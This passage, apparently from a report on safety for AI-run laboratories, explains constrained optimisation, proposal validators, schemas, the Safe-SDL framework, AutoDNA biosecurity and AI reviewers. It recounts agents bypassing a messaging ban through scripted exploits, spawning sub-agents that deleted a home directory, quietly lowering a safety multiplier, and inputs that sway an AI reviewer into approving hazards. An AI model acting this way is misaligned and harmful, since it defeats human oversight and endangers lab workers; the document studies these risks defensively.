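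A more careful method predicts whether an experiment will work separately from how good its result will be. Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this in *Anubis*. After each experiment, the software records whether the experiment succeeded and, if so, the measured result. One model learns from the successes to predict results. A classifier learns from both successes and failures to estimate the probability that an untried experiment will succeed. An acquisition function combines the two models' predictions to choose the next experiment, and both models update after it runs.

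The most obvious way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose three candidate experiments have the following figures.

| Candidate | Expected benefit | Probability of success | Benefit × probability | The same, with the probability capped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The software picks candidate C, even though it has a 65% chance of failing. If the software instead applies a hard threshold of at least an 80% chance of success, only B remains.

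The last column treats every probability above 0.5 as 0.5, as Hickman and colleagues did in most of their tests to keep the search from getting stuck in regions where success was nearly certain. This drops B, the most reliable candidate, from second place to last. That makes sense if a failure wastes an afternoon, but it would be a strange rule for dangerous experiments.

They also tested a blend that gives more weight to the probability of success as failures accumulate. If *c* is the share of experiments that have failed so far, the probability gets a weight of *c* to the power *t*, and the ordinary score gets the rest. With a quarter of experiments failing, *t* = 2 gives the probability a weight of about 6% and *t* = 0.5 gives it 50%, so a smaller *t* is more cautious. (The paper's text states the reverse, which is true of the threshold strategy, where *t* is the minimum probability. An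 operator who followed that sentence for the blend would change the setting in the wrong direction.)

The main benchmark used four mathematical surfaces with forbidden regions. Each strategy made 100 measurements per run, with 100 runs on each surface. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the four surfaces.

| Strategy | Measurements that failed | Average rank for speed of optimisation, out of 11 (1 is best) |
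|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 28–56% | 8.2–9.2 |
| Ignore failures | 63–94% | 6.6–9.7 |
| Give failures the worst result so far | 3–9% | 5.9–7.5 |
| Multiply by the probability of success | 6–50% | 4.2–4.6 |
| Require a probability above 0.2 | 9–84% | 4.9–6.7 |
| Require a probability above 0.5 | 9–50% | 4.1–5.0 |
| Require a probability above 0.8 | 7–16% | 3.5–5.0 |
| Blend, with *t* = 1 | 6–51% | 4.1–4.8 |

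An optimiser that ignores failures does worse than random choice, because a failure adds nothing to its model of results and it proposes the same conditions again. A weak threshold can also do worse than random choice. On one surface, requiring a probability of success above 0.2 led to failures in 84% of measurements, compared with 45% for random choice. With a threshold of 0.8, the optimiser avoided this problem and still performed well, so on these surfaces caution reduced performance very little.

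The results from chemistry were less clear. The first task was to find a solar-cell material among 1,276 candidate crystals, of which only 111 were stable according to earlier calculations. With a threshold of 0.5, the software needed about 52 attempts (4.1% of the candidates), and 75% of them failed. When it ignored failures, it needed about 114 attempts, and 87% failed. Hickman and colleagues put the saving at about 180 failures, but that is more than the total number of attempts the software made when it ignored failures, and their averages imply a saving closer to 60.

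The strictest threshold performed badly on the crystals. If each attempt had really had at least an 80% chance of success, no more than about a fifth should have failed, but 78.5% did. The runs averaged only about 74 attempts in a space where more than nine candidates in ten fail, so the classifier had little to learn from, and its predictions were evidently poor for most of each run.

The second task was to find the most potent of 270 possible leukaemia drugs. The data came from a laboratory that had tried to make 96 of them and succeeded with 71, and models filled in the missing results. With the 0.8 threshold, 20% of attempts failed, compared with 33% when the software ignored failures. But the software also needed about 44 attempts to find the best molecule instead of 21, so there were roughly nine failures in total instead of seven. A lower failure rate is therefore not always safer,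 because the total number of failures matters more than the percentage if each one could hurt somebody.

### Why accidents are poor training data

All these learning strategies have to run some experiments that fail to find out where failures occur. This is tolerable when a synthesis gives no product, but not when failure means an explosion, because the laboratory can't treat the first explosion as a data point and carry on. Hickman and colleagues explicitly assume that violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic". Yet their practical advice goes somewhat further than that assumption allows, because they list the preparation of dangerous substances among the most inconvenient violations. For highly inconvenient violations, they recommend a threshold close to 0.8.

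A threshold of 0.8 is far too low to guard against serious accidents. If each of 100 experiments has an 80% chance of success, a laboratory should expect 20 failures. To keep the chance of even one accident in 100 experiments below 1%, each experiment would need a probability of safety of about 0.9999. A campaign of ordinary size includes too few experiments for any classifier to establish that. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, it takes about 30,000 experiments without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below one in 10,000.

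A threshold is even weaker when a campaign has several constraints. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe setting a minimum probability for each constraint separately, and cite a silicon-film campaign with five quality limits. If an experiment has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five limits, its chance of meeting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reviewer who reads "minimum probability 0.8" in a campaign's settings could easily think that most experiments will meet all the limits.

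The software also needs a record of how each experiment failed. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend recording failed syntheses, broken measurements, cancellations by an operator and automatic safety shutdowns as different outcomes. If the log records all four as the same blank value, the optimiser can't distinguish a mixture that overheated from one whose sample tube went missing.

Many hazards show warning signs before anything goes wrong. If a reaction peaks at 78 °C, just under a limit of 80 °C, that measurement helps predict whether a slightly more concentrated mixture would exceed the limit. When the danger depends on something measurable, such as temperature or pressure, the software can learn from near misses which experiments are likely to exceed the limit.

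### Staying inside a confidence bound

Safe Bayesian optimisation does this by permitting an experiment only if the prediction stays within the limit even after allowing for uncertainty. For an upper limit on temperature, the rule is

predicted temperature + *β* × uncertainty ≤ limit

where the multiplier *β* sets how cautious the software is. Suppose a mixture must stay below 80 °C, the model predicts a peak of 70 °C, and *β* is 2. If the uncertainty is 4 °C, the upper bound is 70 + 2 × 4 = 78 °C and the experiment may run. If the uncertainty is 6 °C, the bound is 82 °C and it may not. The predicted temperature is the same in both cases, and the second experiment fails the test only because less is known about it.

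An ordinary acquisition function adds a bonus for experiments with uncertain outcomes, while a safe one rules them out until results from nearby experiments make them more predictable. Under the safe function, a high expected yield cannot compensate the way it did for candidate C.

The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015 and which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). People first supply at least one experiment that they know to be safe. The software then fits its model and identifies which other experiments satisfy the bound. Among these, it considers the experiments that might be the best or might show further experiments to be safe, and runs the one whose outcome is most uncertain. The permitted set can then grow outwards from the starting point.

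If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt has a mathematical guarantee that, with a probability chosen in advance, it will never run an unsafe experiment during a campaign and will find the best experiment it can reach by safe steps. If the chosen probability is 95%, one campaign in 20 could still break the safety limit, and the chance of at least one violation across 20 independent campaigns could be as high as 64%. SafeOpt may also miss a better experiment if a band of unsafe conditions lies between that experiment and the starting point.

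The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The starting experiments really are safe.
- The true response is of the kind the model can represent, and nearby conditions give similar results.
- The chemist knows an upper bound on how strongly the response can vary. Mathematicians call the relevant quantity the norm of the function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.
- The measurement noise stays within known bounds.
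- The software calculates *β* from the other assumptions.

In the common versions of the theory, *β* is the bound on the norm plus a noise term that grows as results accumulate and as people demand more confidence. If the bound and the noise term are both 2, the correct multiplier is 4. The experiment that passed at 78 °C then has an upper bound of 70 + 4 × 4 = 86 °C and should not have run.

People rarely do this calculation. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used a convenient fixed value, and so lost the guarantee. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most applications still set *β* to 2 or 3. The review adds that such values can give usefully cautious behaviour, but it also cites a team that had safety violations because the model's other settings were wrong.

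The hardest assumption to satisfy is the bound on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently derive one from the knowledge engineers normally have, and cites simulations in which a bound that was too low led to significant violations. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that a very large bound makes the search overly cautious, and Fiedler and colleagues add that it may prevent exploration altogether. *PACSBO* instead estimates the norm from the data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) does the same and proves a safety guarantee. This leaves people with one fewer number to guess, but such a proof still depends on the model suiting the chemistry.

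Fiedler and colleagues offer an alternative that a chemist can understand more easily. The safety of their method, LoSBO, depends on a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error. Suppose a mixture's measured peak was 65 °C, the thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C, and the peak can rise by at most 2 °C for each extra degree on the heater. Raising the heater by seven degrees could bring the peak to at most 65 + 1 + 7 × 2 = 80 °C. If the limit is 80 °C, the software may raise the heater by no more than seven degrees. A chemist can debate whether "2 °C per degree" is realistic, but would find it much harder to debate a norm in a Hilbert space.

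Safe optimisation may still misjudge a runaway reaction, in which the mixture produces heat faster than it can lose it. Raising the heater by one degree can then raise the peak temperature by a hundred, and the slope measured in mild conditions does not predict this jump. Wakabayashi and Otsuka write that standard models may smooth over abrupt changes and understate the uncertainty close to them. Safe optimisation is therefore more trustworthy where the response changes gradually than near the thresholds at which reactions become dangerous.

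Equipment and materials also change during a long campaign. Wakabayashi and Otsuka mention depleted source materials, ageing catalysts and new batches of ingredients, any of which can make old measurements a poor guide to the next experiment. A bound calculated from last month's results may therefore no longer be accurate.

The method is still useful. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites an isotope-separation application in which safe optimisation reduced violations by about 80%. That is a large improvement if a violation spoils a batch. But the remaining 20% or so is still too many if a violation could injure someone, and the chemist then needs a hard limit on quantity or temperature that doesn't depend on the model.

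### What changes when a language model proposes the experiments

The methods described so far work because the same software applies the limits and makes the final choice of experiment. A language model that writes its own experiment and sends it to the instruments has no acquisition function and no permitted set, so none of these guarantees apply to it. It may usually follow limits given in its prompt, but nobody has proved anything about how reliably it does so. King notes that laboratories increasingly use language-model agents as the interface to their equipment, where a wrong command can damage instruments or create a hazard.

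The guarantees can be partly restored if the language model only suggests experiments and the constrained algorithm chooses among them. For example, the model might suggest 50 experiments. The software would then discard those that break a rule or fail the confidence bound, score the rest and run the best. The table compares the two arrangements.

| Property | The language model's choice goes straight to the instruments | Its suggestions pass through constrained selection |
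|---|---|---|
| Every experiment obeys the known constraints | No guarantee | Holds for every rule the software can check |
| Experiments that are likely to fail are filtered out | No guarantee | Holds only as far as the classifier is accurate |
| A measured quantity stays within its limit with a stated probability | No guarantee | Holds if the assumptions of safe optimisation hold |
| The search finds the best experiment it can safely reach | No guarantee | Lost, unless the algorithm can also choose experiments that the model did not suggest |

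The proofs behind the third row were written for algorithms such as SafeOpt, but the confidence bounds that Fiedler and colleagues use hold for any way of choosing experiments, as long as each choice depends only on what has happened so far. A language model that reads the log and suggests the next run can meet that condition. The proof that the search finds the best reachable experiment, however, depends on SafeOpt's own rule for choosing. In principle, then, a laboratory can let a language model suggest the experiments and keep the safety guarantee, but it loses the guarantee that the search will find the best reachable experiment.

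This works only while the model's suggestions use variables the software already knows. The food-dye agent met this condition because it could send only four volumes. If an agent instead suggests a solvent not yet used in the campaign, a constraint function that looks up boiling points may have no entry for it, and a carelessly written function might then return "permitted". Refusing anything it doesn't recognise is the safer default. The learned models have no results for the solvent either. A classifier without relevant data may fall back on roughly even odds, which carry the same weight as near-certainty when the cap is 0.5. Safe optimisation would need a new starting experiment with that solvent, and a person would have to vouch for it.

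An agent that controls the optimiser's settings can also weaken the limits without proposing any unusual experiments. La Agente Óptima chose most of these settings in the liquid-formulation campaign, and in a safe campaign they would include the multiplier *β*. Suppose the agent lowered *β* from 2 to 1.5. The experiment that was rejected because its upper bound was 82 °C would now have an upper bound of 70 + 1.5 × 6 = 79 °C, so it could run. The written limit would still be 80 °C, and a reviewer who checked only that number would find nothing wrong. Wakabayashi and Otsuka want language models' recommendations to stay open to review and people to be responsible for the major scientific decisions. If those decisions are to include safety, people have to set the multiplier, the minimum probabilities and the constraint function themselves, and store them where the agent can read them but not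 change them.

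## Checking each proposal before the instruments run it

Unlike software that chooses from a fixed set of permitted experiments, a language model that writes its own procedures can propose experiments outside that set. A laboratory that uses such a model has to check each proposal before the instruments receive it. Suppose the chemist with 20 reagents now has an agent write the procedures. She keeps her limits: ten forbidden pairs of reagents, at most 80 microlitres in total, and a heater setting of 30 or 40 °C. The agent proposes putting 30 microlitres of one reagent and 20 each of two others into a well on a plate, then heating the plate at 40 °C for 20 minutes.

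### Six checks on one proposal

A validator could examine this proposal in six steps, starting with the one that takes the least work. The table gives one error each step would catch and one it could miss.

| Check | An error it would catch | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The proposal gives no heating time | The agent wrote 200 minutes instead of 20 |
| Permitted materials and methods | Two of the reagents are a forbidden pair | Somebody filled a bottle with the wrong reagent |
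| Quantities | The volumes add up to 90 microlitres | Many small experiments drain into one waste bottle |
| Simulation | The well already contains liquid and would overflow | The liquids don't mix properly |
| Hazard assessment | Two of the reagents are known to give off a toxic gas | All three react in a way that nobody has recorded |
| Instrument state | The heater is still at 70 °C from the previous run | A faulty sensor reads 40 °C when the heater is at 70 °C |

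The later checks depend on the earlier ones. Software can't add up the volumes if one is missing, and it can't simulate a procedure with ambiguous steps. The instrument check comes last because the laboratory can change while the software runs. For example, a lid that was off during the simulation may be back on afterward.

Checks on materials and methods mostly compare a request with lists and fixed rules. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes two early examples. ChemCrow had a tool that reviewed users' requests to stop malicious ones from leading the agent to make something hazardous. CLAIRify, another chemistry agent from 2023, restricted the order of steps in a procedure. Order can affect safety. Chemists pour concentrated acid into water, for example, because water poured into the acid can boil and spit. But a check against a list misses any compound that isn't on it, and a search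 for new molecules consists largely of such compounds.

A check on quantities needs to keep a running total across proposals. The agent's mixture has a volume of 70 microlitres, which is well within the limit. But if the agent fills all 96 wells of a plate with similar mixtures, 6.7 millilitres will eventually reach the waste bottle, and a validator that checks each proposal separately will miss that total. The same weakness would let somebody accumulate a large amount of a product in many small batches.

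### What a simulation leaves out

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes Google's VERID system, which uses a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory that stays in step with the real equipment. Before any part of a procedure runs, VERID copies the twin and tries the procedure on the copy. It tracks the liquid in every well, the supply of pipette tips, the positions of lids and the passage of time. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipettes into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because eight tips span 72.0 mm and the trough is only 71.2 mm long. The agent switched to seven, which span 63.0 mm. A format check would have accepted eight because the robot has eight pipettes.

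Another procedure went wrong even though it had passed the simulation that VERID requires for every procedure. The robot was supposed to halve the concentration of several dyes 11 times in a row. It pipetted at the very bottom of each well, where the dense dye had settled, so it carried about 69% of the dye to the next well at each step instead of 50%. If that happened at all 11 steps, the last well would contain about 35 times as much dye as intended (0.69¹¹ compared with 0.5¹¹). The procedure passed because the simulator tracks volumes, and the volumes were correct. The agent noticed the discrepancy in the measurements and suspected poor mixing, but a person found the cause by watching video of the wells. The mistake wasted a plate of dye, but in a test of a new drug it could make the drug look many times more potent than it is.

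VERID also applies rules about which chemicals are compatible. The published tests used only dyes and water, so they did not measure how well those rules work.

The instrument check must handle faults that no simulation would include. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the ways a biological experiment can differ from its description in software. Cameras can help with some of these. *Chemist Eye*, which monitors laboratories with a model that interprets images, scored 88% at spotting possible hazards and 95% at deciding what to do, on data from a laboratory with three mobile robots. It is useful as an additional check, but a laboratory could not rely on it alone if a missed hazard might injure somebody.

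### Keeping the checks away from the proposer

These checks are simplest to put in the agent's own program, but they are also weakest there because they share the agent's files, memory and passwords. An agent that can edit those files can also edit the list of forbidden pairs, perhaps while trying to fix what looks like a bug. If a check crashes, the rest of the program may keep running without it.

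Software developers have already seen agents get past restrictions of this kind. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, described one that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and bypassed a ban on broadcasting messages. Another recalled an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which ran out of room for their instructions, lost them and deleted the user's home directory. Both accounts are recollections, and neither incident involved a laboratory. But an agent that writes code to control a robot could also work around a restriction or lose track of it. The study recommends enforcing limits on high-risk actions below the level of the prompt, for example by intercepting the agent's commands and giving it as few access rights as possible.

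A separate service with its own passwords can check each proposal, as long as the agent has no other route to the instruments. The service should also send the approved procedure to the instruments itself. If it only replies "approved", the agent could send a different version, whether by mistake or on purpose. The service also needs its own information about the laboratory. If it relies on the agent to report what is in each well, a single error by the agent can make both the proposal and the check wrong.

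Keeping the rules in a separate service protects them from the agent but doesn't improve them. If the chemist forgot to forbid a dangerous pair of chemicals, the service will approve that pair every time.

### Free to talk, but not to run experiments

One way to build such a service is to accept only complete requests that follow a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a request must contain and the values each field may take. In *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) propose that nothing should run unless it is requested this way. They interviewed 18 experts from ten industrial research organisations, who wanted to describe their goals in ordinary language but also wanted the resulting work to be stable and repeatable. The proposal therefore gives the language model conversational authority, so it can interpret goals, suggest actions and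 ask questions. Execution authority, the power to decide what runs, belongs to software that rejects any request that doesn't fit the schema.

Suppose the chemist tells the model to try the reaction "a bit warmer", and the model writes a request for 45 °C. The schema allows only 30 or 40 °C, so the request fails and the model has to ask her what she wants. A request without a heating time would also fail. A required field for the measurement protocol could also have prevented the spectrometer problem in La Agente Óptima's flow-chemistry campaign, although somebody could still have chosen the wrong protocol.

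Many systems have schemas but don't require every action to go through them. If an agent can fill in a form to use the heater but can also write free-form code that controls it, the form doesn't limit what the agent can do with the heater. Strickland and colleagues call such a system "schema-described".

Checking each request separately is not enough either, because two valid steps can make an invalid procedure. In their example, one step loads a dataset and the next trains a model on a column that the dataset doesn't contain. In a laboratory, one step might dissolve a sample in tetrahydrofuran and the next heat "the sample" to 80 °C. Each step may be fine by itself, but tetrahydrofuran boils at 66 °C. To catch this, the software has to track the solvent from step to step and check the whole procedure before any of it runs.

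The evidence for this design is still limited. Strickland and colleagues scored 20 existing systems from 1 to 5 on how strictly they control what runs and how freely people can talk to them. Only two systems, OpenAI's Assistants tool-calling and Microsoft's Copilot Studio with Power Automate, reached 3.5 on both scales, and both check individual requests instead of whole procedures. Language models from three companies did the scoring in 15 sessions. The models largely agreed, but that doesn't show that the systems behave as the scores suggest. Strickland and colleagues had not yet tested their own architecture, and they call testing it the most pressing next step.

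Other groups have built related systems, mostly for calculations and data analysis:

- In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026), the language model produces only a structured statement of what the researcher wants. Ordinary code then builds the workflow, and people validate it before it runs.
- *ChatSpatial*, a system for analysing gene activity across a tissue, has the model select from tools with schemas that people validated beforehand. It doesn't write new analysis code each time.
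- *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) sets out the permitted steps of a calculation as a graph and consults the model only at points that need a scientific decision. On six university-level quantum chemistry exercises, it performed better than the same group's previous system, cost 80% less and ran 4.5 times as fast.

The last result suggests that restricting what an agent can run needn't make it less useful, at least for standard calculations. Unlike a failed calculation, though, a failed experiment is often hard to repeat. A schema is also unsafe if the values in it are wrong. If somebody types 400 instead of 40 as the maximum temperature, the schema will accept a request for 400 °C.

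### Safe-SDL and the smallest correction

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework from several Chinese research institutions, is designed to close the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", the problem that a well-formed command can still cause an accident. It combines a mathematical description of permitted states, a controller that corrects unsafe commands and a transaction that tests each operation before carrying it out.

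The description borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Let *x* stand for the state of the laboratory, including its temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of materials. Each limit becomes an inequality:

*c*(*x*) ≤ 0

If a mixture must not exceed 80 °C, *c* is its temperature minus 80. At 75 °C this gives −5, which is permitted, and at 83 °C it gives 3, which is not. A state is permitted only if it satisfies all the inequalities. Because the limit applies to the mixture's temperature rather than the heater's setting, it can cover a reaction that makes its own heat.

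The controller has to keep the laboratory inside these limits while conditions change. It uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In the heating example, this is the margin left before the limit, 80 − *T*, where *T* is the mixture's temperature in °C. The controller does not let the margin shrink too quickly:

rate of temperature rise ≤ *γ* × (80 − *T*)

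Here *γ* sets how quickly the mixture may approach the limit. Suppose *γ* is 0.1 per minute and the agent always asks for a rise of 3 °C per minute. For now, assume the controller can set the rate of rise directly.

| Temperature of the mixture | Fastest permitted rise (°C per minute) | Rise the controller allows (°C per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 °C | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 °C | 2.0 | 2.0 |
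| 75 °C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80 °C | 0 | 0 |

Up to 50 °C, the controller carries out the agent's request unchanged. At 60 °C, any rise of up to 2 °C per minute would be safe, so the controller picks 2, the closest rate to the agent's request. In general, it chooses the safe command *u* that minimises (*u* − *u*ₐ)², where *u*ₐ is the command the agent requested. This preserves as much of the experiment as possible, and in theory the mixture approaches 80 °C ever more slowly without passing it.

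The guarantee depends on the controller's model of the reaction. Suppose the reaction itself heats the mixture by a steady 1.5 °C per minute, and the model leaves this out. The controller still sends 0.1 × (80 − *T*), but the mixture now warms 1.5 °C per minute faster than that. The temperature settles only when the two effects cancel:

0.1 × (80 − *T*) + 1.5 = 0, so *T* = 95 °C

That is 15 °C over the limit, assuming the equipment can cool as well as heat. A controller with only a heater can switch it off at 80 °C, but the mixture keeps getting hotter. A controller with the right model would start cooling at 65 °C, before the mixture reached the limit. *Safe-SDL* states that the method requires enough control over whatever makes the system dangerous, but a runaway reaction can take that control away.

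The controller also has to measure the temperature often enough. At 60 °C it allows a rise of 2 °C per minute. If it took a reading only every 15 minutes, the mixture could reach 90 °C before the next correction.

### Testing an operation before committing to it

Laboratory commands usually arrive one at a time, and the state of the equipment can change between a command and its completion. *Safe-SDL* handles this with a procedure called CRUTD, named after its first five steps:

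1. **Create.** The agent requests a change, and the software logs the request with the agent's reasons.
2. **Read.** The software reserves the equipment so that nothing else can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. **Undergo.** A simulation follows the whole change, since a mixture can pass through a dangerous temperature on its way to a safe one.
4. **Test.** The software compares the simulated results with the limits, allowing for uncertainty.
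5. **Do.** The instruments carry out the operation, and the software aborts it if the readings depart too far from the simulation.

Finally, the software confirms that the laboratory has reached the intended state and releases the equipment.

*Safe-SDL* illustrates this with a chemical synthesis in which the agent proposed adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicted that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, so the software rejected the command and prompted the agent to add the catalyst more slowly. The agent then proposed adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passed, and the temperature stayed within bounds. Both plans could have had the same quantities and final mixture, so the checks on materials and amounts would not have distinguished them.

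The idea comes from databases, where a transaction either finishes or leaves no trace, but in chemistry nobody can unmix two liquids. *Molecular LLM Agents* lists the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine its risk, along with its authority, the substances and equipment it can affect, and the consequences of a mistake. A repeatable operation needs less protection than one that can't be stopped once it starts, for which most of the protection has to come before the "Do" step.

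The final confirmation can also be wrong. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that made both the intended product and an unexpected by-product of the same mass. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish them, so the system treated the synthesis as successful and continued, producing a complex mixture. The remedy was to add NMR as a second measurement. The mistake spoiled an experiment, but a later step could have been dangerous with the wrong compound in the vial.

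### How well Safe-SDL works in practice

*Safe-SDL* shows mathematically what the controller would guarantee under its assumptions, but offers much less evidence about how often a real laboratory would meet those assumptions. Its examples come from existing platforms, including UniLabOS, the source of the catalyst case. The account of that case omits which reaction was involved and how accurately the simulation had predicted similar ones. Because the software rejected the first plan, nobody learned whether the reaction would have reached 300 °C. If the simulation had wrongly predicted a small temperature rise, the same checks would have let the plan through.

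The framework defines several measures that could settle such questions, including the number of incidents per hour of operation and the share of safe operations that the checks wrongly refuse, but it reports no results for them. It also suggests giving a system more autonomy after it completes, typically, hundreds of operations without an incident. By the rule of thumb used earlier for accident rates, 300 such operations show with 95% confidence only that the incident rate is below about one in 100, which may be acceptable for spilled dye but not for explosions.

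The abstract of *Safe-SDL* also says that "Evaluation against the LabSafety Bench" reveals significant failures in current models. LabSafety Bench gives language models descriptions of laboratory situations and tests whether they can identify hazards, judge procedures and choose the right response to an emergency. But *Safe-SDL* cites only the benchmark's general finding that models frequently miss hazards. It gives no scores and doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell how badly any of them did or whether newer ones have improved. Even low scores would show only that laboratories need safeguards, not that these particular safeguards work.

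Early safety benchmarks mostly tested whether models followed policies in text. The more recent *LABSHIELD* (2026) is closer to laboratory work. It tests, from the equipment operator's position, whether a model recognises hazards and makes safe decisions at several levels of risk. Laboratory hazards can be hard to see, as with transparent glassware, and the harm is typically irreversible, so a good score in a written test is not enough reason to remove a check.

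### AutoDNA and the difference between working and harmless

AutoDNA, a molecular biology laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has extensive operational checks that do not address misuse. Its developers described it in *Nature* on November 4, 2026. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and AI agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the procedure, write code for the instruments and adjust the plan after seeing the results. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that the control system checks the programs, tracks the state of each instrument and schedules the equipment. In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA wrote digital information into DNA, stored it and read it back correctly, using 11,382 hardware operations.

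That run is good evidence that the laboratory can coordinate a long procedure. Even if each operation had a one in 10,000 chance of failing, a run of that length would finish without a failure only about a third of the time, so such a laboratory needs ways to catch and recover from errors. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people were still needed to build and configure the laboratory, prepare reagents, replace supplies and deal with a few equipment failures.

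AutoDNA also runs its agents' instrument code in a simulation before using it on the real equipment. Turner explains that this might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. The simulation doesn't assess whether the experiment should happen. Code for making a harmful piece of DNA could pass because the machines would run it correctly. Operational checks like this could even help somebody with bad intentions by finding mistakes that would have made the experiment fail.

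The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks raised a different concern in *Nature*'s news coverage, which Turner quotes: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Lucks thinks it is important to keep a person in the loop. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan with more guardrails, including steps that a person must explicitly authorise and the ability to monitor and pause experiments. So Chen largely accepts the need for more human control, but the published demonstrations did not test these safeguards.

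James Zou, who wrote a commentary for *Nature*, argues that laboratories should screen proposed experiments before running them, especially as more people gain access. "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity," Zou says. Screening addresses a problem that Lucks's objection leaves open. A person watching a robot move clear liquids between wells may not know what the DNA in them could do. They could pause the machine if it jammed, but would have little reason to pause a harmful experiment that was running smoothly.

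Screening requires information that a simulation does not. A reviewer would need to know which biological material the experiment uses or makes, what the user wants it for, and whether the user is allowed to do that work. They would also need to see related requests, because several harmless-looking experiments can be parts of one harmful project. Turner adds that laboratories should control access and record who authorised each experiment. He also wants them to test the complete system, including whether screening detects prohibited experiments when agents can act as well as write text.

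Turner notes that AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, with no cells or animals, and that the paper doesn't establish that a novice could carry out dangerous work. The case for screening depends on what happens as autonomous laboratories become more capable and easier to use.

### When one AI reviews another

Nobody can write a fixed rule for every hazardous experiment, so some developers use a second AI to review what the first one produces. SciGuard, an agent for chemistry, is an early example. According to Nanowerk (2025), it considers the intent of a user's question, consults guidelines, chemical databases and regulations, and then decides whether to let an AI model's answer through. For instance, it can block a request for instructions to make a banned compound. But SciGuard reviews questions and answers, so success at that would not show that it can review a procedure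 written for instruments.

The main advantage of an AI reviewer is that it can assess the effect of a whole procedure. A good reviewer might recognise that three reagents that each pass a list check would together make a prohibited product, even though that product does not appear in the proposal. An AI can also review every proposal, including those that arrive while the chemist is asleep.

However, the reviewer may miss the same hazards as the proposer. The University of York's *York study warns AI synthesis tools could lock-in toxic solvent use* (2026) reports that AI tools trained on chemistry patents could make it harder for chemists to give up traditional hazardous solvents. If the proposer and reviewer both learned from those patents, the reviewer might treat a toxic solvent as normal for the same reason the proposer chose it. Two AIs that each miss 10% of hazards would together miss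 only 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same ones.

A reviewer can also be persuaded to approve an experiment it should reject. *Molecular LLM Agents* warns that carefully written inputs can get past a model's safety training and lead it to propose ways of making hazardous compounds. The proposer's explanation of its experiment could contain such inputs. A laboratory could show the reviewer only the procedure, but that would remove information about the purpose of the work, which matters for detecting misuse.

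Unlike a fixed rule, an AI reviewer may also give different answers to the same proposal. If it refuses a hazardous experiment 90% of the time, and the agent submits that experiment five times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, assuming the attempts are independent. This can happen without any bad intent, because software ordinarily retries after an error. The validator should therefore log each refusal, as the Toronto system of Liu and colleagues does, and send any repeat of a refused proposal to a person.

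An AI reviewer is safest when it can stop experiments but can't approve anything a fixed rule forbids. Its mistakes then can't widen the written limits, although people may still check less carefully because they assume the AI has already checked.

False alarms also take up people's time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are hazardous, and the reviewer catches nine of the ten but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The chemist receives about 59 proposals, including 50 false alarms. If she spends 13 minutes on each, as people did on each experiment in the catalyst campaign mentioned earlier, she needs almost 13 hours to find the nine hazardous ones, and she never sees the tenth.

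## Deciding what a person must approve

Automatic checks can accept or refuse most proposals, but a laboratory still has to decide which ones need a person's approval. It can require approval for each experiment, each batch or the whole campaign, or only for proposals that the software flags as unusual or risky.

### What each level of approval costs

The table compares the time a chemist would spend at each level for a hypothetical campaign of 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The number of mixtures comes from a study described in the next section. The review times are assumptions, as is the 1% share of mixtures that the software flags.

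| Level | What one approval covers | Number of approvals | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every experiment | One mixture | 29,527 | 2 minutes | 984 hours |
| Every batch | One plate of about 62 mixtures | 480 | 15 minutes | 120 hours |
| Whole campaign | The written limits | 1 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Exceptions only | The written limits, then each flagged mixture | 1, then 295 | 8 hours, then 15 minutes | 82 hours |

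Approving every mixture would take almost six months of full-time work. The laboratory would also have to stop whenever the chemist went home.

Approving every plate takes only three weeks because the reviewer spends less than 15 seconds on each mixture. That may be enough if the plate follows a pattern, such as one pair of reagents per row with the amounts rising from left to right, because she can then check the ends of each row. If the agent has chosen 62 unrelated mixtures, she can't review them properly in 15 minutes. Reviewing a plate instead of single mixtures does let her see how much of each reagent will end up in the waste bottle.

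Approving the whole campaign at once takes the chemist the least time, and she can spend all of that time on the most important decisions, such as which pairs of reagents to forbid. After that, nobody reviews an experiment before it runs, so the value of her approval depends on how good the written limits are.

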